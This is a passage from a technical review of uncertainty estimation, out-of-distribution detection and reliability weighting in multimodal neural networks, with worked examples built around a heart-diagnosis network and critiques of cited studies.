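The third case is probably more typical than the second, and most of its entropy is shared. In the last case the ensemble gives no warning, even if both members are wrong for the same reason. This can happen when they learned the same misleading pattern from the same training data.

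Researchers differ on whether disagreement between networks can identify unfamiliar inputs when training data are plentiful. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that it can't, because more data reduce disagreement on all inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, assume instead that the networks agree on familiar inputs but continue to disagree on unfamiliar ones.

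The argument depends on whether the training data determine how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. If many different networks fit all the familiar inputs equally well, they can still disagree about an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues support their view with an experiment in which only the final linear layer was uncertain and the features came from a network they did not retrain. More data can determine a single linear layer much more easily than a whole deep network, so their experiment demonstrates the problem for last-layer methods but is weaker evidence against full ensembles.

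### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to provide the same information in one run. For each of K classes, it outputs a non-negative number e_k called the evidence. The usual version, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, then calculates

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S.

The numbers α_k define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The larger S is, the narrower the distribution and the smaller the uncertainty u. For two classes:

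| Evidence | Probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 49 and 49 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 |

A softmax would give 0.5 for both of the first two rows. The evidential network has the advantage of being able to distinguish a lack of evidence from plenty of conflicting evidence.

The difficulty lies in training the network to produce the right amount of evidence, because the training labels show only which class was correct. The loss rewards a high probability for the correct class and adds a penalty, with strength λ, that pulls the distribution back towards u = 1. Shen and colleagues prove that, for a common group of these losses, the ideal result is

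α_k = 1 + η_k / λ,

where η_k is the true probability of class k for that input. Since the true probabilities add up to one, S equals K + 1/λ for every input of the kind seen in training. With two classes and λ = 0.1, u is always 0.17. With λ = 0.01, it is always 0.02. The designer's choice of λ therefore sets the uncertainty, and the number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

Their experiments agree with the proof. As they trained evidential networks on more data, test accuracy rose but the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The measured aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be a fixed property of the data. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise conclude that such measures are relative rather than absolute.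 So a value of u can at most be compared with other values from the same network.

Defenders accept much of this. Liu and colleagues agree that u does not fall to zero with unlimited data, but argue that it represents a third quantity, distributional uncertainty, which concerns the class probabilities for a particular input and excludes uncertainty about the network's parameters. They show that u rises with the severity of image corruption, closely following two other measures of distributional uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different trend. But u and the other two measures come from the same Dirichlet distribution, and the paper's own derivation shows that all three are roughly proportional to 1/S when S is large, so their close match mostly follows from the formulas. The rise with corruption is more informative because the formulas don't require it.

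*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to study users' clicks, defends the method more modestly. It acknowledges proofs that minimising evidential losses collapses the distribution to a single point. This matches the formula above, where S becomes infinite as λ approaches zero. The paper therefore treats evidential learning as a heuristic and uses an entropy term and early stopping to prevent the collapse.

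Shen and colleagues also accept that evidential networks detect foreign inputs efficiently. When they varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, smaller values always improved this detection, which suggests that a large gap in S between familiar and foreign inputs matters more than a meaningful uncertainty estimate. As a remedy, they propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained this way generally detected foreign images and wrong answers better than ordinary evidential networks did. The method needs extra computation only during training, since only one network has to run afterwards.

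Liu and colleagues report that evidential networks also detect images from outside the training dataset much better than Monte Carlo dropout. In separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images, their method scored 88.3 and dropout 45.6 on a precision-based measure with a maximum of 100. They took baseline results from earlier papers or published networks, so differences between the networks, and not just the uncertainty signals, may contribute to the gap. The dropout score also looks suspicious, because random guessing would score about 50 if the test used all 10,000 test images from each dataset.

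### Energy and distance scores

Other scores aim directly at unfamiliar inputs. The energy score uses the size of the logits, which the softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Lower energy should mean a more familiar input. The cat-and-dog classifier gives the same probabilities for the logits 4 and 0 as for −6 and −10, but the energies are −4.0 and 6.0. An energy threshold can therefore flag the second image even though its confidence is 0.98. This works only if unfamiliar images produce lower logits, which ordinary training does not require.

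Shen and colleagues show that evidential networks rely on almost the same quantity as the energy score. Replacing exp(z_k) with α_k turns the energy into −log S, so ranking inputs by low S is the same as ranking them by high energy. The two methods can therefore share failures.

Distance scores use the features instead. To calculate the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training images through the network and compute the average features μ_c of each class c, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within classes. A new input with features h gets the score

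d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The matrix adjusts for normal variation. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A difference of 2 from the class average adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption that each class forms one cluster with the same shape. Engineers store the features of the training images, usually scaled to length one, and measure the distance from the new input to its k-th closest stored example. A larger k, such as 50, makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. Storing and searching the features takes memory and time.

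### Results on corrupted and foreign images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) is the classic test of confidence under corruption. They trained image classifiers on clean data and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. Calibration worsened as corruption increased for every method they tried. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but under strong corruption it did clearly worse than methods that take epistemic uncertainty into account. Deep ensembles were the most reliable overall, and about five networks seemed to be enough.

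The networks tested in 2019 are now old, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found two years later that newer architectures, especially ones without convolutions, lost less calibration under such shifts. The 2019 experiment still shows why engineers can't judge a signal on clean data alone.

Li, Sha and colleagues recently compared scores on familiar and foreign images together. They used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and a transformer trained on ImageNet. For each score, they averaged the risk over all levels of coverage, counting every accepted foreign image as an error, so lower values are better. "Similar" foreign images resemble the training classes, while "distant" ones include digits and textures.

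| Score | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, distant | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Energy | 0.206 | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.221 | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| Softmax and energy | 0.198 | 0.342 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
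| Softmax and nearest neighbour | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |

Among these four scores, the softmax probability is the best or nearly the best in three of the four columns, partly because the measure also counts wrong answers on familiar images, which distance scores don't aim to detect. On ImageNet with distant images, combining the softmax probability with a distance score lowers the average risk from 0.098 to 0.077. Combining it with energy adds almost nothing, perhaps because energy comes from the same logits.

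The combined scores have a built-in advantage, however. At each coverage, Li, Sha and colleagues picked the best pair of thresholds on the test data itself, so adding a score can never make the result worse. In a separate check, they chose the thresholds on validation data with CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, then tested them with handwritten digits. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the proportion of accepted answers that are right with the proportion of familiar images that are accepted and answered correctly. F1 was 24.4 with the softmax alone and 26.0 with two scores, compared with 31.9 for two scores when the thresholds were chosen on the test set. The second score still helped, but its gain of 1.6 points was much smaller than the 5.9 points lost by choosing thresholds on a different kind of foreign image.

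Better training reduced risk more than a better score did when the foreign images were similar to the training images. With the softmax probability alone, a training method that combined stronger image alterations with averaged parameters reduced the CIFAR-100 risk from 0.202 to 0.173. No second score in the table brought the risk below 0.197. Some of the gain from training came from accuracy, which rose from 77.3 to 81.7 percent.

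### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a network's structure can make it highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU network replaces negative intermediate values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input.

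Now multiply an input by a growing number t. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

z_k = a_k + t v_k,

where a_k and v_k are constants. Unless two classes tie for the largest v_k, one logit pulls further and further ahead of the rest, and its softmax probability approaches 1. If the gap between two logits grows by 0.01 for each unit of t, then at t = 1,000 it has grown by 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.99995. Temperature scaling only delays this, because dividing a growing gap by a constant still leaves a growing gap.

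The proof has limited relevance to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, but it matters more for inputs without a fixed range. For example, a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit may be 1,000 times too large, and the heart network could make a prediction with near certainty. The energy score may also miss the error, since a large positive logit makes the input look familiar. A distance score is more likely to detect it, provided that the features also move away from those of the training data.

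Averaging predictions over uncertain parameters can limit overconfidence far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) places a probability distribution on the last layer's parameters. For a two-class network, both the logit and its uncertainty then grow in proportion to the distance from the data, so the averaged confidence levels off below 1. That level moves closer to 1 as more training data make the parameters less uncertain.

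### Can a network learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A more general obstacle is that training data usually contain no examples of what the network should reject. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether any algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can approach the best possible detector as its data grow, for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a given class of problems. They prove that none can if the two kinds of input overlap.

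Suppose a certain type of blurry image makes up 30 percent of familiar inputs and 10 percent of foreign ones. If 200 of 1,000 inputs are foreign, the system will receive 240 familiar blurry images and 20 foreign ones, so it should accept this type. If 900 are foreign, it will receive 30 familiar and 90 foreign ones, so it should reject it. The training data contain only familiar images, so they are the same in both cases, and no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

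Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some restrictions, for example when the two groups do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this guarantee helps little in practice. But a hospital doesn't need a detector for every conceivable input. If it knows which electrode faults occur and roughly how often, the impossibility result no longer applies in the same way.

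Li, Lu and colleagues found a related limit in features. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect images of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs were almost the same as its features for cats.

To find out how much of the error is unavoidable, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on foreign images similar to ImageNet. They call this shortfall from 1 irreducible for any detector that uses the features, but a linear classifier may miss differences that a more flexible one would find, so the true minimum could be lower.

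Another part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the shift. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

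Scores based on logits also did poorly. Across 14 image classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. A language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90 percent of the sentence pairs from two other datasets. But one of those datasets uses the same task and labels, so accepting its pairs may often have been right.

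Showing the network foreign examples during training only partly helps. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an additional "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on foreign images. It improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images that still belonged to the known classes. For noisy ECGs that still contain useful information, this loss of accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

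Modelling the distribution of familiar inputs directly does not solve the problem of detecting foreign ones either. Such a model estimates how probable an input is among familiar data, but the decision depends on how that probability compares with the input's probability among foreign data. Li, Lu and colleagues found that a simple density model detected foreign images better when it was made to fit ImageNet features less well.

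The benchmark by Li, Sha and colleagues supports a limited defence of these scores, although it isn't a reply to this criticism. Adding a distance score reduced the risk on ImageNet, even though distance in feature space is only a proxy for unfamiliarity. A signal can therefore be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. Their objection is strongest when the foreign inputs resemble the training classes or when nobody knows what those inputs will be. For a familiar type of fault, engineers can collect examples and measure whether the proxy works.

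## Networks that weigh several inputs by reliability

The signals in the previous section give one number for the whole input. A network with several sources can instead compute a reliability weight for each, as the heart network does. A low weight for the ECG would show the doctor that the ECG is unreliable and limit its effect on the answer, but only if the weight falls when the source gets worse.

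### The best weights for two noisy sensors

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity. Their errors are independent and average zero, with variances (average squared errors) v₁ and v₂. If a combined estimate gives the first sensor a weight of w and the second 1 − w, its error variance is

V(w) = w² v₁ + (1 − w)² v₂.

The derivative, 2w v₁ − 2(1 − w) v₂, is zero at the best weight, which gives

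w = (1/v₁) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂), V = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

Statisticians call 1/v a sensor's precision. Each sensor's weight is its share of the total precision, so the rule is called inverse-variance weighting.

If the first sensor has an error variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1, their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, which is lower than that of either sensor alone. The table shows what happens if the second sensor degrades to a variance of 16.

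| True variance of second sensor | Variance the system assumes | Weight of second sensor | Claimed variance of estimate | True variance of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |

If the system accounts for the fault, including the degraded sensor still slightly reduces the variance from the first sensor's 4. If it doesn't, the true variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 16 = 10.4, so ignoring the second sensor would be much better. The system still reports the same certainty as before the fault.

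The rule also fails when its assumptions about the errors are wrong. If the second sensor reads 5 units too high every time, the estimate is 4 units too high, but the computed variance does not reflect this error. A false input, such as another patient's laboratory results, is closer to this case than to random noise. Shared errors make the computed variance too low. If two sensors, each with a variance of 1, always make the same error, the combined estimate also has a variance of 1, but the formula gives 0.5.

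### Learning the weights from the task alone

Most networks receive no explicit information about how noisy their inputs are. Orhan and Ma, in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016), argue that networks can learn to account for uncertainty without special machinery for it, even if the feedback in training contains no probabilities.

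The two sensors show why this is possible. Suppose the second sensor has a variance of 1 in half of the training examples and 16 in the other half, and engineers train a network to minimise its squared error. If the network can't tell the two halves apart, it does best with a constant weight of 0.32 for the second sensor, which gives an average squared error of 2.72. If the noise is visible in the input, as it often is in an ECG trace, the network can lower the average to 2.0 by using a weight of 0.8 when the variance is 1 and 0.2 when it is 16. It can therefore reduce its error by learning to recognise the noise, even though the training labels don't include noise levels.

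The reward disappears if every training example has a clean second sensor. A constant weight of 0.8 is then ideal, and training doesn't determine what the network will do with a noisy sensor later. It may still reduce the weight, or it may behave as in the last row of the table. The reward also disappears if the noise leaves no trace in the input, for example when a sensor outputs a single plausible number.

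### How networks expose their weights

An ordinary network spreads its weighting of inputs over thousands of parameters, so engineers who want to read that weighting have to build an explicit version into the design. A common way is to add a gate, a small network that outputs a weight for each source. *Latent Variable Algorithms for Multimodal Learning and Sensor Fusion* (Guo, 2019) describes a gate that produces new mixing weights at every time step for networks that process sound and video, with the stated aim of estimating how reliable each sensor is.

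Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction*, built a gate for a matching task, such as choosing the chest X-ray that belongs to a given ECG and set of laboratory values. The gate compares the features of each candidate X-ray with those of the ECG and turns their similarity into a weight w between 0 and 1. It then replaces the ECG features e with

w e + (1 − w) n,

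where n is a learned neutral vector. A weight near zero removes most of what the ECG contributed.

A gate can have far less influence than its name suggests. He, Wang and Wu (2026), in *RAMamba-Net*, infer which of two speakers a listener is paying attention to from brain activity and eye movements. Their gate outputs two weights α that add up to one, and the network multiplies the features of each source by

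1 + 0.1 × (α − 0.5).

This factor stays between 0.95 and 1.05, so even a source with a weight of zero keeps 95 percent of its strength. The network has also mixed information from each source into the other before this step. Adding the gate raised accuracy from 77.2 to 80.0 percent on one dataset and from 87.9 to 88.4 percent on another. The paper credits the gate with suppressing unreliable inputs, but its noise test measures only accuracy and compares the full network with one that lacks both the gate and the mixing step. Changing the features by at most 5 percent is unlikely to explain much of the robustness to severe noise.

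Another option is to have the network predict a variance for each source. If a network predicts a measurement y with a mean μ and variance σ², engineers can train it to minimise

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

For a given set of errors, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error. Minimizing it therefore fits the predicted variance to the observed errors, at least on inputs like those in the training data.

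A product of experts combines such predictions by multiplying them. Each source supplies a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with its own mean and variance, and the product is another Gaussian. Its precision (the inverse of its variance) is the sum of the individual precisions, and its mean is the average of the individual means, weighted by their precisions. If a source is missing, the network leaves it out of the product.

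For classification, sources can supply evidence instead of variances. Han and colleagues, in *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021), train an evidential network for each source. They turn its evidence e_k for each class into a belief b_k = e_k / S, with S and the uncertainty u = K / S calculated as in the previous section. For two sources, their rule is

b_k = (b_k¹ b_k² + b_k¹ u² + b_k² u¹) / (1 − C), u = u¹ u² / (1 − C),

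where the raised numbers label the sources and C is the amount of conflict, found by multiplying each belief of one source by the other source's beliefs in different classes and adding up the products. The rule comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) describes it as a reduced version of the original rule for this theory.

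Suppose the X-ray supplies 8 units of evidence for an enlarged heart and none against, so its belief is 0.8 and its uncertainty 0.2.

| ECG evidence for and against | Combined beliefs | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.96 and 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 8 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.11 |

An ECG that provides no evidence leaves the X-ray's result unchanged, as it should when the ECG is known to be useless. But in the last row, the uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.11 even though the two sources contradict each other completely. A noisy ECG that produces strong evidence for the wrong class would therefore change the answer and make the network look more certain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) makes the related criticism that the underlying theory assumes the sources are consistent.

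The sources' uncertainties may also be on different scales. Shen and colleagues proved that an evidential network's uncertainty can depend on a training setting rather than on the data, so a source may get more weight only because its network was trained differently. *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (2026) raises this issue for the same family of methods.

### The Oxford heart network

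Palo and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, combined a product of experts with a separate reliability weight. Their network turns each source m into 32 means μ_m and 32 variances σ_m², and then calculates a single weight r_m between 0 and 1 from these numbers. For each of the 32 positions, the combined precision and mean are

τ = 1 + Σ_m r_m / σ_m²

μ = (1/τ) Σ_m (r_m / σ_m²) μ_m.

The 1 comes from a fixed prior, which acts like an extra source that always gives a value of 0 with a variance of 1. Without the prior, and with every r_m equal to 1, this is ordinary inverse-variance weighting. As r_m approaches zero, source m loses its influence. A final small network turns the 32 combined means into the probability of an enlarged heart.

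The variance σ_m² is meant to show how concentrated a source's evidence is, and the weight r_m how much to trust the source. However, only the ratio r_m / σ_m² enters the formulas. A weight of 0.4 with a variance of 2 gives a precision of 0.2, and so does a weight of 0.8 with a variance of 4. Both pairs lead to the same answer and the same training loss, so training can't distinguish between them. Palo and colleagues point this out and warn against reading r_m as a probability that the source is good. The variance has a similar weakness. Training rewards correct diagnoses but, unlike the loss for predicted variances, never compares σ_m² with an observed error.

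They tested the weights on kinds of damage that were absent from training. For the ECG, they added random noise at three strengths and cut off values outside the normal range. For the laboratory values, they blended in increasing amounts of random numbers, which completely replaced the original values at the highest level. The table gives averages over the test patients for one trained copy of the network. The last column averages each patient's ratio r_m / σ_m², so it differs from the ratio of the averages in the other two columns.

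| Source and damage | Reliability weight | Variance | Effective precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values, none | 0.366 | 2.98 | 0.140 |
| Laboratory values, mild | 0.304 | 3.10 | 0.113 |
| Laboratory values, moderate | 0.196 | 3.96 | 0.063 |
| Laboratory values, severe | 0.107 | 5.85 | 0.027 |
| ECG, none | 0.447 | 5.32 | 0.123 |
| ECG, mild | 0.396 | 5.30 | 0.112 |
| ECG, moderate | 0.357 | 4.63 | 0.108 |
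| ECG, severe | 0.513 | 3.34 | 0.230 |

For the laboratory values, the weight fell and the variance rose, as they should, and the effective precision fell by about 80 percent. For the ECG, the weight fell by 20 percent up to moderate noise, but the variance fell too, so the effective precision dropped by only 12 percent. Under severe noise, the ECG's weight rose, its variance fell further, and its effective precision nearly doubled. A rough estimate, made by putting the average precisions into the formula for the combined mean, is that the ECG's share of the result grows from about 7 to 12 percent. The prior accounts for more than half of the result.

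The experiment doesn't establish why the ECG weight rose. Severe noise may have produced features unlike any in training, for which the weight calculation gives arbitrary results. Each source's weight depends only on that source's means and variances, so it can't reflect noise that the earlier layers filter out or encode as a clear signal. It also can't reflect a conflict with the other sources. For example, clean laboratory results from the wrong patient would probably get a normal weight.

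The weight worked best on the laboratory values, the source that mattered least. The network's average AUROC was slightly higher without them (0.766) than with all three sources (0.758), so ignoring random laboratory values did not hurt performance. Removing the ECG, by contrast, made the network worse. The X-ray's weight also rose slightly under severe blur and noise, from 0.554 to 0.570, but that damage hardly affected the AUROC, so there was little reason for the weight to change.

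The weights responded even less in a second task, in which the network predicted death within 48 hours from hospital records, vital signs, X-rays and text. The researchers damaged one source at a time by zeroing up to half of its precomputed features and adding noise. Under severe damage, the weight for the records fell only from 0.951 to 0.944, and the weight for the vital signs rose from 0.915 to 0.922.

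A network can still perform well when its signal of input quality is poor. With severe ECG noise, the full heart network had the highest AUROC of the eleven fusion methods compared, at 0.745. Its training on incomplete sets of sources probably explains more of this than the weights do. Without that training, adding weights to a plain product of experts lowered the AUROC under severe ECG noise from 0.712 to 0.695. On the mortality task, adding the weights to an otherwise identical network raised the average validation AUROC with missing sources from 0.810 to 0.825. But without a training term that keeps predictions from incomplete and complete inputs similar, adding the weights lowered it slightly, from 0.812 to 0.810.

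### Weights that did follow the damage

Mišić and Horii (2026), in *Sensory Precision Inference for Multimodal Arbitration under Uncertainty*, calculate the weights while the network is in use. They gave each handwritten digit an image and two artificial sets of numbers that stood for sound and touch. The network combines the three inputs into a shared description z and tries to reconstruct each input from it. It then repeatedly adjusts z and the precision of each input to reduce

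½ × precision × (sum of squared reconstruction errors) − (d/2) × ln(precision),

plus terms that keep both close to their expected values. Here d is the number of values in the input. Without those extra terms, the best precision is one divided by the average squared reconstruction error, so an input that the shared description can't explain automatically loses influence.

In a test on 100 digits at five noise levels, the precision of the noisy input fell as the noise increased, whichever of the three inputs the researchers damaged. In the full version, which also learns what precision to expect for each kind of digit, the precision of the clean inputs also rose. The strongest noise varied only as much as the data, so it is unclear whether the trend would continue under the kind of heavier damage that reversed the Oxford ECG weight.

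To test a different fault, Rheude and colleagues built artificial examples in which two inputs together determine a third, then replaced one of the two with the corresponding input from another example. The replacement looks normal by itself, as a laboratory report from the wrong patient would. When every example contained one such swap, the gate raised the share of correct matches from 33 to 87 percent. On average, the gate gave the swapped input less weight than the intact one, and the difference tended to grow as swaps became more common.

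Rheude and colleagues treat only the average trend in the weights as meaningful, not the weight in an individual case. Their results on hospital data also show how much the gain depends on the fault. On a dataset with the same three sources as the Oxford heart network, matches rose only from 45.6 to 46.7 percent, and the gate left the features almost unchanged. On a larger medical dataset, a gate with fixed weights for each pair of sources, which can't respond to the individual case, did worse than no gate (64.5 against 65.7 percent).

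| Network | Fault | Same fault in training? | What determines the weight | Did the weight follow the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo and colleagues, laboratory values | Random values | No | Features of that source | Yes |
| Palo and colleagues, ECG | Added noise | No | Features of that source | Up to moderate noise |
| Mišić and Horii | Added noise | None described | Reconstruction error | Yes |
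| Rheude and colleagues | Input from another example | Yes | Match with the candidate | Yes, on average |

None of these studies trained the weight on labels marking damaged inputs. The gate instead learned from training examples with swapped inputs, which the network could match correctly only by giving the swapped input less influence. Mišić and Horii's precision has its own measure of error, which the network can calculate for a new input without a label. The Oxford weight had neither, so its training didn't guarantee a good response to unreliable inputs. It responded well to random laboratory values but badly to ECG noise. However, the faults, tasks and networks all differ, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training examples from that of the weight's design. Training the Oxford network on some noisy ECGs and testing it on a different kind of noise would test the effect of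 training examples more directly.

Comparing sources measures whether they agree, not whether they are correct. Mišić and Horii combined two inputs from different digits and hid the third input. When they gave one of the two a higher starting precision, the shared description tended to settle on that input's digit. If both inputs are equally clean, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. With three sources, two that share an error could outweigh a correct one.

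### Confidence after a source is removed

Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, propose that a network's confidence should not rise when engineers remove a source, which they can check without knowing the right answers. The requirement also covers noisy sources. If removing a noisy ECG makes the network more confident, the network must have treated the noise as evidence. In the paper's experiments, existing methods sometimes became more confident when a source was removed.

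The requirement is too strict for individual cases. Suppose the X-ray alone puts the odds of an enlarged heart at 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. A sound ECG then shows a pattern that is six times more common in normal hearts, which lowers the odds to 9 to 6, a probability of 0.6. Removing the ECG correctly returns the confidence to 0.9. But averaged over many patients, a network with correct probabilities is at least as confident with an extra source as without it, so a rise in average confidence after a removal shows that the network's probabilities are wrong. If the extra source is pure noise, the requirement also holds in each case, because removing it would not change an ideal network's confidence.

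The Oxford design satisfies a version of the requirement by construction. Removing a source takes a positive term out of the combined precision, so the combined variance can't fall. But the doctor sees a probability computed only from the combined means. Suppose the X-ray gives a mean of 2 and the ECG a mean of −1, each with an effective precision of 1. Together with the prior, they give a mean of 0.33 and a variance of 0.33. Without the ECG, the mean is 1 and the variance 0.5. If higher means point to an enlarged heart, removing the ECG raises the predicted probability of that diagnosis even though the combined variance has grown. Palo and colleagues didn't test whether the combined variance is calibrated against the errors in the final answer.

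### Trust from outside the network

All the weights so far come from the network that the bad input may have misled. An ECG recorder that checks the contact of its electrodes could supply independent information. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, developed a system that accepts such information and carries it through to the answer. It describes every input value by three numbers that add up to one: trust, distrust and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for an input and s against it, these are

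r / (r + s + 2), s / (r + s + 2), 2 / (r + s + 2).

Eight good readings and no bad ones give a trust of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. Each of the network's parameters also gets three such numbers, based on the quality of the training labels and on how strongly training kept correcting that parameter. A second calculation then runs alongside the network without changing its output. At each neuron, it reduces the trust in each incoming value according to the trust in the parameter that multiplies it, then averages the results.

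This calculation can reveal problems that are not visible in the input. Ouattara and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which some sixes and nines had a small patch in the corner and the wrong label. The network still recognised clean sixes 97.6 percent of the time, about as often as clean threes, but the calculated trust in its answers was 0.50 for sixes and 0.88 for threes.

It is much less useful for measuring how far an answer depends on a bad input, because it doesn't account for the size of the parameters or of the values passing through the network. An input that the network barely uses can lower the trust as much as one that determines the answer. It can also understate the effect of a bad input, as it did with the patch. The patch made the network misclassify 99 percent of sixes, but when the researchers marked it as fully distrusted, the distrust in the answer was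 only 0.011. The patch covers 16 of 784 pixels, or 2 percent, so the averaging gave it very little weight.

Ouattara and colleagues also tested the system without outside information. They estimated the trust in each pixel from how well that pixel fitted the training data. The table shows the AUROC for detecting damaged digits, clothing images given to a digit classifier, and digits given to a clothing classifier.

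| Signal | Damaged digits | Clothing among digits | Digits among clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of the pixels alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| Full system | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.781 |
| Full system, all pixels fully trusted | 0.639 | 0.896 | not tested |
| Softmax probability | 0.631 | 0.883 | 0.805 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.743 | 0.978 | 0.988 |

Nearly all the ability to detect damage comes from the trust in the pixels, as the researchers stress. Carrying that trust through the network lowers the score in the first two columns. In the third column, the check on the pixels does worse than guessing, because digits are mostly black and use only pixel values that are also common in clothing images.

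Outside information about a fault isn't enough to decide how much weight the input should get, either. An electrode contact alarm could make the heart network drop the ECG, although on average the network did better with a severely noisy ECG than with none. The best weight depends on how much useful signal remains, which the alarm doesn't measure.

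## Whether attention and attribution reveal the unreliable input

Networks that use attention already compute a weight for each part of the input, so engineers can read these weights without adding a gate. As with a gate, the weights can reveal an unreliable input only if they reflect each source's effect on the answer and fall when a source gets worse.

### A high weight on a small vector

Attention computes two lists of numbers for each input element i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The network compares a further list, the query q, with each key to set the weights, then averages the values:

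α_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

output = Σ_i α_i v_i,

where d is the length of a key. The weight α_i doesn't depend on the size of v_i, so an element can have a high weight and still add almost nothing.

Suppose the scores q·k_i / √d are 2 for the ECG, 1 for the X-ray and 0 for the laboratory values. For simplicity, each input's value is a single number and the output is the logit for an enlarged heart.

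| Source | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output if the value is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| X-ray | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Laboratory values | 0.09 | −2 | −0.18 | 1.05 |

The output is 0.87, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. The ECG receives two thirds of the attention, but setting its value to zero only lowers the probability to 0.69. Setting the X-ray's value to zero lowers the probability to 0.47.

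Deleting an element tests its influence differently from blanking it. If engineers delete the ECG and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the output rises to 2.39, a probability of 0.92, because the ECG's large weight had left less for the X-ray.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for an answer. They mainly used recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward in a hidden state, with one attention layer on top. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (how fast the output changes as the word's input values change) and the change in output after deleting the word.

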